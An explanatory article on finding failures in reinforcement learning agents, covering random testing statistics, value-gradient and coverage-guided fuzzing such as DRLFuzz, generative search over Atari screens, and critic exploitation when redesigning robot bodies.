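# Gradient-guided and random search for failures in reinforcement learning agents

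## Random sampling and value gradients as ways to test an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers have trained agents this way to drive cars, control robots and play games. An agent with an excellent average record can still fail from a few starting situations, which testers want to find.

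Testers can draw starting situations at random and watch what the agent does, but this can take an enormous number of trials when failures are rare. They can also use a by-product of training, a neural network that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given situation, and change a situation step by step so that the prediction drops. This takes far fewer trials if the prediction is good, but may find no failures if it is bad.

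### A cart and a pole

The standard small example is the cart-pole task. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a reference page from a widely used library of simulated environments, describes a pole hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns a reward of 1. An episode, or single run, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

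The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, which in cart-pole is the number of steps before the episode ends. Many training algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 99.3 for a full 500 steps and 95.1 for a fall after 300 steps, so a clear failure and a perfect run differ by only about four points.

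The value function gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows its policy. In the notation of *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), v(s) = E[G | S = s], where G is the return from state s onwards. The function q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Nobody knows these functions exactly for a complex agent. A critic is a neural network trained to estimate a value function, and its estimate can be wrong. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (2023) explains that training has to fit the critic to data because it cannot minimise the true error directly without knowing the exact function. A Q-network estimates the return of each available action in a state. For cart-pole, it takes four numbers as input and outputs two estimates, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. An agent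 that always takes the action with the higher estimate needs no separate policy network, and the larger output serves as the estimated value of the state.

### What counts as a failure

A test case is a starting configuration of the environment from which the agent runs for one episode. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026), the cart can start anywhere within 0.9 units of the centre, at a velocity of up to 0.3 either way, with the pole up to 3 degrees off vertical and turning at up to 2 degrees per second. Gymnasium's default draws all four numbers from between −0.05 and 0.05. The test range is therefore 18 times as wide for position, six times as wide for velocity, about the same for angle, and slightly narrower for angular velocity.

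The tester does not change the environment once the episode starts. A lot of earlier work instead disturbed the states during the episode. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) object in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that such attacks produce states that could not occur in reality and measure robustness to tampering rather than whether the policy meets its requirements.

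Software testers call the rule that decides between pass and fail an oracle. For cart-pole, Lin and colleagues use the environment's own limits, so the agent passes if it keeps the pole within 12 degrees and the cart within 2.4 units for 500 steps. This rule nearly matches the reward, but in some tasks the two differ. Zolfagharian and colleagues separate functional faults, in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it collects too little reward. A car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and earn a higher reward, so a tester who looked only at the return could rate its least safe drives highly.

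An episode that breaks the rule should count as a failure only if some policy could have succeeded from the same start. For example, a cart that starts a centimetre from the edge of the track and is moving outwards at speed will leave the track whatever the controller does, so the episode is not evidence of a flaw in the controller. Without this condition, a search method could seem to find many failures by collecting impossible starts.

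Lin and colleagues count a test case as valid if some sequence of actions passes it. They confirmed that the most difficult cases in their ranges are solvable, and published agents that pass the cases the tested agents fail. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compare the agent with a second, independently trained policy, and accept a failure only if the second policy succeeds from the same start. This method is cautious because it discards any start from which both policies fail, even if a third could have succeeded.

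The two groups even seem to disagree about whether one starting state is valid. In the mountain-car task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Kang and colleagues give a standing start at the bottom as an example of an invalid input, while Lin and colleagues treat practically the same start as the hardest valid one.

A test must also find failures that remain in the finished agent. Agents fall constantly during training, but many of the starting configurations that make them fall cause no trouble later. *DreamTest* (2026) therefore targets configurations on which the trained agent still fails, and reruns the final agent on each candidate.

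The failure rate is the share of test cases on which the agent fails, and it is meaningful only alongside the distribution the cases come from. Widening the cart's starting range can raise the rate even if the agent stays the same.

### The arithmetic of random testing

Random testing draws test cases independently from a fixed distribution and runs the agent on each. The tester only needs to know whether the agent passed or failed each test. If the failure rate is p, the expected number of tests up to and including the first failure is 1/p. The probability that n tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)^n, because each test passes independently with probability 1 − p.

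If each random test has probability p = 0.001 of finding a failure, the tester expects to run 1,000 tests to find the first one, but 1,000 tests will find none with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

| Random tests run | Chance of seeing no failure when p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

To have a 95% chance of at least one failure, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. With p = 0.001, the exact answer is 2,995 tests and the approximation gives 3,000.

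Medical statisticians call the reverse of this calculation the "rule of three". If none of n patients suffers a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives 3/n as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability when n is larger than 30. An agent that passes 3,000 random tests may therefore still fail once in a thousand episodes.

Measured results fit the formula. Lin and colleagues found 226 failures in 100,000 random cart-pole tests, which implies an average wait of about 442 tests. Over 20 repetitions, random testing took an average of 491.5 tests to find its first failure. Chance can easily explain the difference, because the standard deviation of these waiting times is about equal to their mean, which makes an average over 20 runs uncertain by roughly 100 tests either way. The same caution applies to any comparison of search methods based on a few dozen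 runs.

Random testing takes more episodes when failures are rarer. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand without falling, and which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They calculated that a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than were used to train the agent, for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. A tester who ran fewer could easily have seen no falls. They also point out that a car maker that wants confidence in a crash rate below one in 100 million miles would have to drive at least that far.

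### Following the gradient of a value function

A critic offers a shortcut, because it attaches a number to every starting state before anyone runs an episode. Value-gradient search changes a test case step by step in the direction that most lowers this number:

x' = clip(x − η × ∇V(x))

In this formula, x is the current test case, V is the critic's estimate and η (eta) is the step size. The gradient ∇V(x) lists how fast the estimate rises as each number in x increases. Subtracting it moves the test case toward a lower estimate. The clip operation resets any number outside its permitted range to the nearest limit, which keeps the search within the starts the tester allows.

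In a made-up example of one step, each of the four cart-pole numbers is scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the current start is (0.80, 0.30, 0.10, −0.20). The gradient there is (−60, −20, 10, 0), so the critic's estimate falls as the cart starts further to the right or moves faster in that direction. With a step size of 0.005, the new start would be (1.10, 0.40, 0.05, −0.20), but clipping reduces the first number to 1.00. If the slopes hold over that distance, the estimated return drops by about 14.5. The tester then repeats the step from the new start.

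None of this needs a simulation. The computer passes the four numbers through the network once to get the estimate, then works backwards through the layers to get the slopes. An episode can take 500 rounds of physics and 500 decisions by the policy. Uesato and colleagues found that running the environment takes more computation than evaluating networks, even with relatively fast simulators. The critic can make estimates without new episodes because it learned from those run during training. However, only a new episode can confirm a failure. If the critic is wrong, a hundred gradient steps may end at a starting state from which the agent easily balances the pole.

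Gradient-guided search requires access to the network's weights, which the tester needs to compute the gradients. The inputs must be able to change by small amounts, as a position can, rather than only in whole steps, like the number of obstacles. The test case must also be an input to the network. In cart-pole, the starting configuration is the network's first input. Where a configuration describes weather or traffic and reaches the network only as a rendered image, the tester would also need the renderer's gradients.

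Zolfagharian and colleagues classify testing methods by the access they require. White-box testing requires the system's internals and its training data, data-box testing requires only the training data, and black-box testing requires neither. Value-gradient search is white-box because it uses the agent's weights, even if the training data are unavailable. Random testing is black-box. Researchers label the methods in between inconsistently, so it is safer to check what information a method uses. For example, Zolfagharian and colleagues call their method, STARLA, data-box, while Lin and colleagues list it as white-box and mention that it uses the agent's Q-values.

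A tester without the weights can still search locally, using only the rewards that the agent collects. Jordana, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics*, describe the simplest version, greedy local search. It adds a small random change to the current point and keeps the new point only if its score is better. Each trial takes one episode. Estimating a gradient from outcomes takes more. The usual finite-difference method changes one number at a time and needs n + 1 evaluations for n numbers, so each step takes five episodes for cart-pole, which has four numbers, and 67 for the 66-number driving scenarios that Kang and colleagues use. Jordana and colleagues also describe a method that changes all the numbers at once in a random direction. It needs only two evaluations but gives a noisier estimate of the gradient.

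Searching by reward has a deeper weakness, which shows up in cart-pole. As Lin and colleagues point out, every passing episode earns exactly 500. Small changes to a starting state that passes therefore usually leave the score unchanged, so greedy local search finds no improvement and keeps sampling around its starting point.

A critic's estimate usually slopes in such regions, even though the exact value function is as flat over the passing starts as the reward is when the agent and environment contain no randomness. The slope may come from random actions during training, which make starts near the edge riskier, or from earlier, clumsier versions of the policy. Both could point towards real weaknesses. The slope may also be estimation error, and the tester cannot distinguish these causes from the gradient alone.

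### Global and local search

Random testing is closely related to pure random search, a general optimisation method that draws points without regard to earlier results and keeps the best one. Jordana and colleagues note that under mild conditions this method converges to the global minimum, the lowest point in the space, but that it performs poorly in practice because the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

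*Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) shows that, for the functions it covers, the expected gap between the best of λ random points and the true minimum shrinks at least as fast as a constant times λ^(−2/d), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving that bound takes 2^(d/2) times as many points, or four times as many in the four dimensions of cart-pole and more than eight billion times as many in 66 dimensions. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) shows that in high dimensions, with any realistic number of evaluations, random search converges much more slowly than classical estimates of this kind suggest.

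A tester needs to find only one failure, not the global minimum, and the number of random draws this takes depends only on p. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) treats the search for a nearly optimal point in the same way, in terms of how many uniform draws are needed to hit the nearly optimal region with a given probability. Dimension matters because it affects the fraction of the space that failures occupy. If failures fill a box that spans a tenth of each dimension's range, the box takes up one part in 10,000 of a four-dimensional space and one part in 10^15 of a 15-dimensional one.

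A large number of inputs is weak evidence on its own that random testing will be hopeless, because failures need not be confined to one small region. Lin and colleagues tested a walking humanoid whose starting state was described by 47 numbers and found 112 failures in 100,000 random tests, or about one in 900. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, random testing stayed competitive on simple tasks, but guidance became more important as the environments grew more complex.

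Local search saves tests by building on what it has already found. If the score falls steadily towards a failure, a few dozen steps may find one that would take thousands of random draws, and the saving tends to grow with the number of dimensions. But local search can stop too early. Plain gradient descent is prone to end in a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it but higher than the lowest point elsewhere. Random changes can help a search escape. Jordana and colleagues note that even greedy local search eventually reaches the global minimum under some regularity conditions, but this is little guide to how it will perform with a finite number of tests.

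A local search stagnates when further steps produce no better test cases, or no new ones. This can happen before the search has found a test case the agent fails. Restarting from a new random point can end the stagnation, but the search then has to repeat the descent.

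## DRLFuzz: changing starting states along the gradient of a Q-network

One remedy for stagnation is to record the test cases already tried and drop new ones that add nothing to the record. Wan, Li and colleagues (2024) combined such a record with gradient steps in DRLFuzz, which they describe in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*. They attribute agents' occasional failures to training on a biased mix of environment settings.

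*AgentFuzz* (Li, Wan and Özbek, 2022), an earlier four-page workshop paper, shares two authors with DRLFuzz. As Kang and colleagues describe it, AgentFuzz generates diverse starting states, adds up the reward in each episode, and labels the episode a failure if the total falls below a preset threshold. The threshold works in cart-pole, where only a passing episode earns 500. But in the lunar-lander task, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, Lin and colleagues found successful landings with low rewards, so a threshold set too high would count some of them as failures.

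### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing tests software automatically by running a program on many generated inputs and checking for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts as seeds, which it modifies to create more inputs.

When the program is an agent, a seed is a starting state. Lin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DRLFuzz, describe it as a white-box method that uses a coverage-guided algorithm and changes its seeds with the gradient of the Q-network. In the usual loop of a coverage-guided fuzzer, the gradient then takes the place of random changes:

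1. The tester fills a pool with initial seeds, such as random starting states within the permitted ranges.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed from the pool, either at random or by a rule that favours promising seeds.
3. It moves the seed one gradient step towards a lower estimate from the Q-network.
4. It clips any number that has left its range. If the ranges depend on one another, it may have to discard the case instead.
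5. It runs the agent for one episode from the new start and records whether the agent failed.
6. It compares the new case with the coverage so far. If the case adds something, it joins the pool as a seed. If not, the fuzzer drops it and returns to step 2.

A step that yields nothing new therefore uses one episode and leaves the pool unchanged. The fuzzer can continue from a different seed, which may take the search to a different region without a full restart.

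If the fuzzer picks the same seed again and takes a gradient step of the same size, it gets the same test case, because the network's gradient at that point has not changed. Random changes don't have this drawback, but a gradient-guided fuzzer needs a source of variation, such as added noise, a changing step size or a rule that retires used seeds.

Discarding seeds can end a search early. Kang and colleagues gave several fuzzers 12 hours each, but two that discard seeds aggressively, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, ran out of seeds within four hours on the mountain-car task and within eight on a simulated two-legged robot. On the robot, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in each of five runs. It started with 1,000 seeds, so it probably found one failure per seed and then stopped.

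### Which output to push down

The largest output of a Q-network is the estimated value of the state, so it is the natural output to lower. This works well until the estimate for another action exceeds it.

Suppose the network estimates the value of pushing left from a cart-pole starting state at 92 and of pushing right at 90. A step along the gradient of the first output lowers it to 86 but raises the second to 91. The agent would now push right, and the state's estimated value has dropped only from 92 to 91. The next step follows the gradient of the second output and may undo much of the first step. The search can zigzag like this along the boundary where the two actions have equal estimated values. Smaller steps narrow the zigzag but slow progress.

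Some agents have no Q-network of this kind. Kang and colleagues tested a driving agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy and a critic for the state's value, but no estimate for each action. A tester could follow that critic's gradient directly. Their two-legged robot can choose from a continuous range of actions, which rules out a separate output for each one. Its critics instead take the state and an action together as input. The tester would feed in the action π(s) that the policy chooses, and the gradient would have two parts:

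∇V(s) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂π/∂s)ᵀ ∂Q/∂a

The first part measures how the estimate changes with the start if the action stays the same. The second adds the effect of the agent choosing a slightly different action from the new start. Without the second part, the slope would be wrong wherever the policy reacts strongly to small changes in the start and the estimate depends on the action.

### What coverage means for an agent

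An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, so a fuzzer can use the lines executed to detect whether an input has triggered new behavior. A standard neural network carries out the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every state, so a single decision can execute nearly all of its code, and the next thousand decisions add almost no coverage.

Fuzzers for agents therefore need another definition of novelty. The black-box fuzzer in *MDPFuzz* (2021), which is guided by rewards, treats new sequences of states during an episode the way conventional fuzzers treat newly executed code. A tester could also measure how far a new starting state is from all earlier ones, or record which of the network's units become active. Lin and colleagues do not specify which measure DRLFuzz uses.

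What the fuzzer keeps depends on how it measures the difference between cases. Two nearby starting states can lead to very different falls, and the fuzzer might discard the second if it compares only starting states. It would keep the second if it compared state sequences, but it would then have to run the episode and compare a longer record.

### How much better than random search?

In Wan and colleagues' 2024 experiments on several benchmark tasks and agents, DRLFuzz generally produced 60% more failed cases than random search.

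Finding 60% more failures in total does not necessarily mean finding the first one sooner. If each test were 1.6 times as likely to fail, the expected wait for the first failure would drop from 1,000 tests to 625 for an agent that fails once in 1,000 random tests. But once a fuzzer has found one failure, it can often find dozens more by slightly changing the test that produced it. Lin and colleagues point out that most studies count total failures, and that many methods are good at finding clustered ones. A method could therefore take longer than random testing to find its first failure and still find 60% more overall.

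The comparison also depends on whether both methods get the same number of tests or the same amount of time. Kang and colleagues compared random testing with QDFuzz, a fuzzer that searches for failures with different kinds of behaviour. On the two-legged robot, 5.56% of QDFuzz's tests revealed a distinct, valid failure, against 1.81% for random testing. But QDFuzz ran only 131,919 tests in 12 hours, while random testing ran 444,764, so QDFuzz found slightly fewer such failures in total (7,330 against 8,026).

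DRLFuzz may lose less time than this, since computing a gradient takes little time compared with running an episode. The time spent on its coverage measure could matter more, especially if DRLFuzz has to compare each new case with thousands of earlier ones.

### Mean pairwise distance

Wan and colleagues also measured how different the failures were from one another. The mean pairwise distance was 4.6% to 14.1% higher for DRLFuzz than for random search. To calculate it, a tester takes every possible pair of failures, measures the distance between the two, and averages the results:

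MPD = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here n is the number of failures and d is a distance, commonly the straight-line distance between starting configurations. Three failures that lie 3, 4 and 5 units apart have a mean pairwise distance of 4. The inputs need a common scale before distances are calculated. In cart-pole, the starting position varies far more than the pole's angle in radians, so without rescaling, the angle would hardly affect the distance.

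The reported increase in mean pairwise distance is good evidence that the extra failures were not just small variations on a single fall. If DRLFuzz had found the same 100 failures as random search plus 60 near-copies of a typical one, the mean would have dropped by about 14%.

A higher mean pairwise distance is weaker evidence that the failures were spread widely. If ten failures are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, their mean pairwise distance is 0.41. If five sit at each end, it is 0.56, or 36% higher, even though there are only two different starts. Gradient steps could produce this pattern, because a search that repeatedly reaches the permitted limits accumulates test cases there. An increase of 4.6% to 14.1% could come from a broader spread, more failures at the edges, or both.

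Other measures penalise such clusters. Lin and colleagues estimate the entropy of a set of test cases from the distance between each case and its tenth-nearest neighbour, so tightly packed groups lower the estimate. They measure all the test cases a method generates, whereas Wan and colleagues report the distance between failures.

Different starts can also lead to the same kind of failure. Kang and colleagues clustered the failing starts and, separately, the agent's movements in those episodes. On the two-legged robot, the failures found by SeqDivFuzz covered an average of eight clusters of starts but only two of movements. Those found by QDFuzz covered two clusters of starts and 16.4 of movements, and those found by random testing covered two and 15.8. A tester who measured only the distance between starts could easily prefer SeqDivFuzz, even though it kept finding the same few kinds of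 fall.

### Gradient or coverage

DRLFuzz differs from random search in at least three ways. It builds on earlier test cases, uses a gradient to change them, and uses coverage to decide which to keep. The 60% figure measures the combined effect of these differences, so it does not show that the gradient helped.

An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method and keeps the rest, could separate the effects of the gradient and coverage. To test the gradient, the tester would replace each gradient step with a random step of the same length. If the number of failures stayed the same, the gradient would have added nothing, and the gain would have come from reusing seeds or from coverage. To test coverage, the tester would keep the gradient but randomly select which cases to store, at the same rate as before. Running all four combinations would also show whether the two parts work better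 together. They might, since the gradient tends to lead many seeds to the same place and coverage could filter out the repeats.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2025) found that another fuzzer, MDPFuzz, usually did better with its coverage model removed. This is a reason not to assume that every part of DRLFuzz helps, but the result may not apply to DRLFuzz because MDPFuzz uses no gradient and defines coverage differently.

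Neither of the two large comparisons from July 2026 re-ran DRLFuzz, so the 60% figure still rests on the 2024 experiments. Lin and colleagues mention DRLFuzz as related work but compare their own method only with others that need no access to the agent's weights. Two of their four agents were also trained with PPO and would have had no Q-network for DRLFuzz to use. Kang and colleagues also left out AgentFuzz and one other method, because these two lacked public code or were hard to replicate.

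### Training on the failures

Wan and colleagues also used the failures to fine-tune the agents, training them further from their existing weights. They found that this could eliminate failures caused by too little exploration during the original training. For example, fine-tuning gives an agent that has rarely encountered a fast-moving cart near the edge of its track more practice with that situation.

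Further training can also make the agent worse at things it did well. Kang and colleagues tested this in 2026 on the two-legged robot, using failures found by random testing and by five fuzzers other than DRLFuzz. They mixed 10,000 recorded steps from failed episodes with 90,000 from the original training data and gave each step from a failed episode ten times the weight, so slightly more than half of the examples drawn for training came from failures.

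Among the fuzzers, QDFuzz had the largest drop in failures found after fine-tuning, from 2,418 in 12 hours to 1,414, or 41.5%. But on a separate set of 1,000 random starts, the robot's failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. About 15 of the 19 failures came from starts where the original agent had succeeded, which implies that fine-tuning fixed about 12 of the original 16. Random testing also found 15.1% more failures in the fine-tuned agent than in the original.

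Larger sets of failures were not necessarily more useful for training. SeqDivFuzz found only 85 failures, far fewer than any other method, but only its set made the agent more robust against all six methods. After the agent was fine-tuned on this set, random testing found 17.5% fewer failures, although the failure rate on the separate 1,000 starts stayed at 1.6%.

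## When the gradient leaves familiar states: Atari screens and robot bodies

DRLFuzz changes a few numbers and can reset any that leave their permitted ranges. This is usually enough to keep a cart-pole starting state realistic, but not an image. An Atari agent may take in a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, and nearly every combination of permitted brightness values is noise that the game could never show. The network still returns an estimate for such an image, but it was not trained on images like this, so there is no reason to expect the estimate to be accurate.

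Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) ran into this problem in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* when they searched for screens that would reveal how trained agents behave. They started from random noise and changed the pixels to push the agent's output in a chosen direction. The search often ended in local minima or in "fooling examples", images that produce the desired output but look nothing like the game. Blurring, shifting, rotating and rescaling the image during the search did not fix this, although these techniques help with networks that classify photographs.

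### Descending through a model of the game's screens

They solved this by searching realistic screens instead of all possible images. They recorded 10,000 frames while the agent played, with a tenth of its actions chosen at random, and trained a generative model on these frames for about four hours on one graphics card.

The model's encoder compresses a frame into 100 means (μ) and 100 standard deviations (σ), which describe a normal distribution in a 100-dimensional "latent space". The decoder takes a point from this distribution and draws a full screen from it. The model is trained to make the redrawn frame resemble the original and get the same response from the agent. Training also keeps the distributions close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random point in the latent space decodes to a plausible screen.

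An ordinary model of this kind tends to leave out the ball in Pong, because the ball covers so few pixels that omitting it hardly affects the average error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the pixels that most influence the agent's choice. To test this, they let the agent play while it saw only redrawn frames. In Pong, it scored 14 on real frames, −8 on those from an ordinary model and 14 on those from the weighted one. In Q*bert, its score still dropped from 64 on real frames to 31 on the weighted model's frames, so the redrawn frames must have left out or distorted something it relied on.

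To find a screen of interest, the search changes x, the list of averages and spreads, to minimise an "energy":

E(x) = T(q) + α × R(x)

Here q is the list of the Q-network's estimates for the screen that the decoder generates from x, and the target T measures how far those estimates are from what the tester wants. The regularizer R grows as x moves away from the standard normal distribution, and α sets its weight. The gradient runs back through the Q-network and then the decoder, so each step changes the latent numbers in x rather than changing the pixels directly. Without R, the search could drift to parts of the latent space from which the decoder was not trained to generate screens.

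For a situation with no good way out, even the best action needs a low estimate. Rupprecht and colleagues use a soft maximum, a weighted average in which higher estimates count for much more:

T⁻(q) = Σ qᵢ e^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

Suppose the estimates for three actions are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The weights are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the target is (2 × 7.39 + 1 × 2.72 + 0 × 1) / 11.11, or about 1.58. With β = 5, the target is 1.99, almost the maximum, and as β approaches 0, it approaches the plain average of 1. When two actions tie for the highest estimate, they get equal weight, so a step lowers both. This smooths out the zigzag that occurs when a search lowers only the largest output.

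### What the screens revealed

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues also tried a different target, maximising the agent's estimated value of one action at a time, and many of the resulting screens showed an almost empty oxygen meter. Going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is low, but these screens appeared for all the other actions too. They concluded that the agent had not learned to surface. They then watched it play several episodes and found that it mostly died from running out of oxygen rather than from hitting enemies.

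This shows that generated screens can reveal a real flaw, but not that they find flaws faster than random sampling, because the experiment includes no count of failures or tests for either method. The flaw was also not rare. If suffocation was the main cause of death, a tester watching a few ordinary episodes would probably have noticed it. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that the 10,000 recorded frames could have revealed it too, but argue that reviewing a handful of generated screens is much easier.

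Later work provides some evidence that such screens help people. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, altered Atari screens just enough to make the agent choose a different action. In their user study, people without machine-learning expertise were better at identifying a flawed agent when shown these screens than when shown the most similar real screens or no explanation.

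A generated screen is only a picture, and the game cannot start from it, so the tester has to recreate the situation or look for the same behaviour in ordinary play. Generators can avoid this limitation if they produce something a simulator can run. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the generator produces sensor noise for a simulated car, and in one scenario 21.34% of its samples caused a collision.

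Rupprecht and colleagues used the low-value target on a driving agent they had trained in a simulator where pedestrians cross only when it is safe. The generated scenes showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent did not recognise this danger. When they moved it to a simulator where pedestrians cross while looking at their phones, it ran people over.

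Value-gradient search alone would probably have missed this failure, because the agent apparently did not give low estimates to imminent collisions with pedestrians. The researchers found it by noticing what was missing from the scenes, which requires a person who knows what should be there. Near-collisions may also have been missing because the generator, which presumably learned from the same careful pedestrians, could not produce them whatever the agent's estimate.

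### Using a critic to redesign robots

The Atari experiments did not measure how wrong the agent's estimates became as the search moved away from familiar screens. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) measured this error for robot bodies. It followed a critic's gradient towards higher values to design robots that walk better, whereas a search for failures follows the gradient towards lower values. Errors in the critic can therefore leave a designer with a robot whose value it overestimates, while a tester wastes episodes on starts that it underestimates and the agent handles well.

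They described each robot's body with a list of numbers, such as masses, foot sizes and motor limits, scaled to run from −1 to 1 with the existing design at zero. The list had 358 numbers for the four-legged Unitree Go2, 514 for the MIT Humanoid and 688 for the six-legged Golem. For each robot, they trained a policy and a critic on random variations of the body, then froze both. The search took 50 gradient steps from a random design. Measuring how well the resulting robot actually walked required a rollout, in which the policy controls the new body in simulation.

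To keep the search where the critic was reliable, they used a trust region, a limit on how far it can move from a reference point. Theirs is a soft limit that subtracts a penalty from the critic's estimate:

J(f) = V(f) − λ × ‖f − f_ref‖² / d

Here f is the candidate design, f_ref is the existing one, d is the length of the list and V(f) is the critic's average estimate over a set of stored states. The main experiments use λ = 100. The table compares this with a search without a penalty (λ = 0), with results averaged over three starting designs per robot.

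| Robot and penalty | Critic's estimate, start → end | True return at start | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, λ = 0 | 2.4 → 6.2 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Go2, λ = 100 | 2.4 → 5.8 | 27.6 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Humanoid, λ = 0 | 2.3 → 5.6 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid, λ = 100 | 2.3 → 5.4 | 0.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
| Golem, λ = 0 | 0.6 → 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
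| Golem, λ = 100 | 0.6 → 5.2 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

For all three robots, the search without a penalty would have looked better if judged only by the critic's estimates. This is critic exploitation, in which a search finds inputs where the critic's errors favour the search's goal. *FlowDPG* (2026) points out that a higher score from the critic being optimised does not show whether the gains are real or come from exploited errors.

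A critic can be fairly accurate on average and still be exploited, because the search favours designs that the critic overrates. Bohlinger and Peters tested this by moving random designs away from the reference. As the designs went from 25% to 100% of their full offset, the Go2's return fell from 40.1 to 19.0, and the critic's estimate also fell, from 5.60 to 2.35. They conclude that the search exploits particular regions of the design space and that the critic does not overrate distant designs in general.

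The humanoid results are less reassuring. As the offset grew from a quarter to half of its full size, the average return fell from 27.9 to 13.1, but the estimate fell only from 5.32 to 5.24. These averages are uncertain because they come from only three random designs per robot.

### Extending a design until it fails

Bohlinger and Peters also took a design that the search had found with the penalty and multiplied its offset from the reference by α. Setting α = 0 gives the reference, α = 1 gives the design the search found, and larger values continue in the same direction. Their critic has three output heads that each make an estimate. The heads share the layers that first process the joints and feet, but each also has several layers of its own. Each cell in the table gives the true return, the average estimate and the disagreement between the heads.

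| α | Go2 | Humanoid | Golem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0 / 5.63 / 0.04 | 30.4 / 5.32 / 0.00 | 19.7 / 4.96 / 0.02 |
| 1 | 42.1 / 5.80 / 0.01 | 30.7 / 5.41 / 0.00 | 19.8 / 5.08 / 0.01 |
| 2 | 42.4 / 6.02 / 0.12 | 31.4 / 5.46 / 0.01 | 21.2 / 5.20 / 0.08 |
| 3 | 42.4 / 5.98 / 0.12 | 30.6 / 5.48 / 0.02 | 9.6 / 5.34 / 0.23 |
| 5 | 38.6 / 4.52 / 0.61 | 4.4 / 5.03 / 0.16 | 5.0 / 2.20 / 1.26 |
| 8 | 0.7 / 1.60 / 0.68 | 0.0 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.0 / 0.74 / 0.46 |

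Between α = 1 and α = 5, the humanoid's return fell by 86%, but the critic's estimate fell by only 7%. Golem's estimate was highest at α = 3, where its return had already halved. By α = 8, the estimates had also collapsed. The critic was therefore most misleading at intermediate distances, where it still gave high estimates to designs that were already failing.

Part of the gap comes from discounting. The critic estimates the discounted return, with γ = 0.99. When a robot falls halfway through an episode of 1,000 steps, the discounted return hardly drops, while the true return drops by half.

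Discounting does not seem to explain the humanoid's result at α = 5, though. The humanoid earned about a seventh of its usual return. If its reward per step stayed the same, it must have fallen after about 140 steps on average, which would cut the discounted return by at least about a quarter.

The disagreement between the heads rose before the return collapsed, so it could serve as a warning, but a cutoff is hard to choose. A cutoff of 0.1 would stop the Go2 at α = 2, when it still walks as well as ever. It would stop Golem at α = 3, when its return has already halved, and the humanoid at α = 5, when it can barely walk. A cutoff low enough to stop the humanoid at α = 3 would also reject the Go2's reference design.

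Bohlinger and Peters tried to replace the distance penalty with limits based on disagreement among the three heads, but these limits did not work reliably. The heads had learned from the same data and sometimes gave similar estimates that were catastrophically wrong.

### How much the gradient contributed

The penalty pulls every design towards one that engineers have already refined, so the improvement could come from the penalty rather than the critic. Bohlinger and Peters checked this with a search that followed only the penalty. Over ten random starting designs per robot, the full search raised the return by 20.6 for the Go2, 28.8 for the humanoid and 16.9 for Golem. The penalty alone raised it by 19.6, 28.0 and 16.4, so the critic's gradient added at most one point for each robot.

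Even the extra point for the Go2 is doubtful, because the full search gained 20.6 points only at λ = 100. It gained about 14 points at each of the seven other positive values tested, which ranged from 5 to 300.

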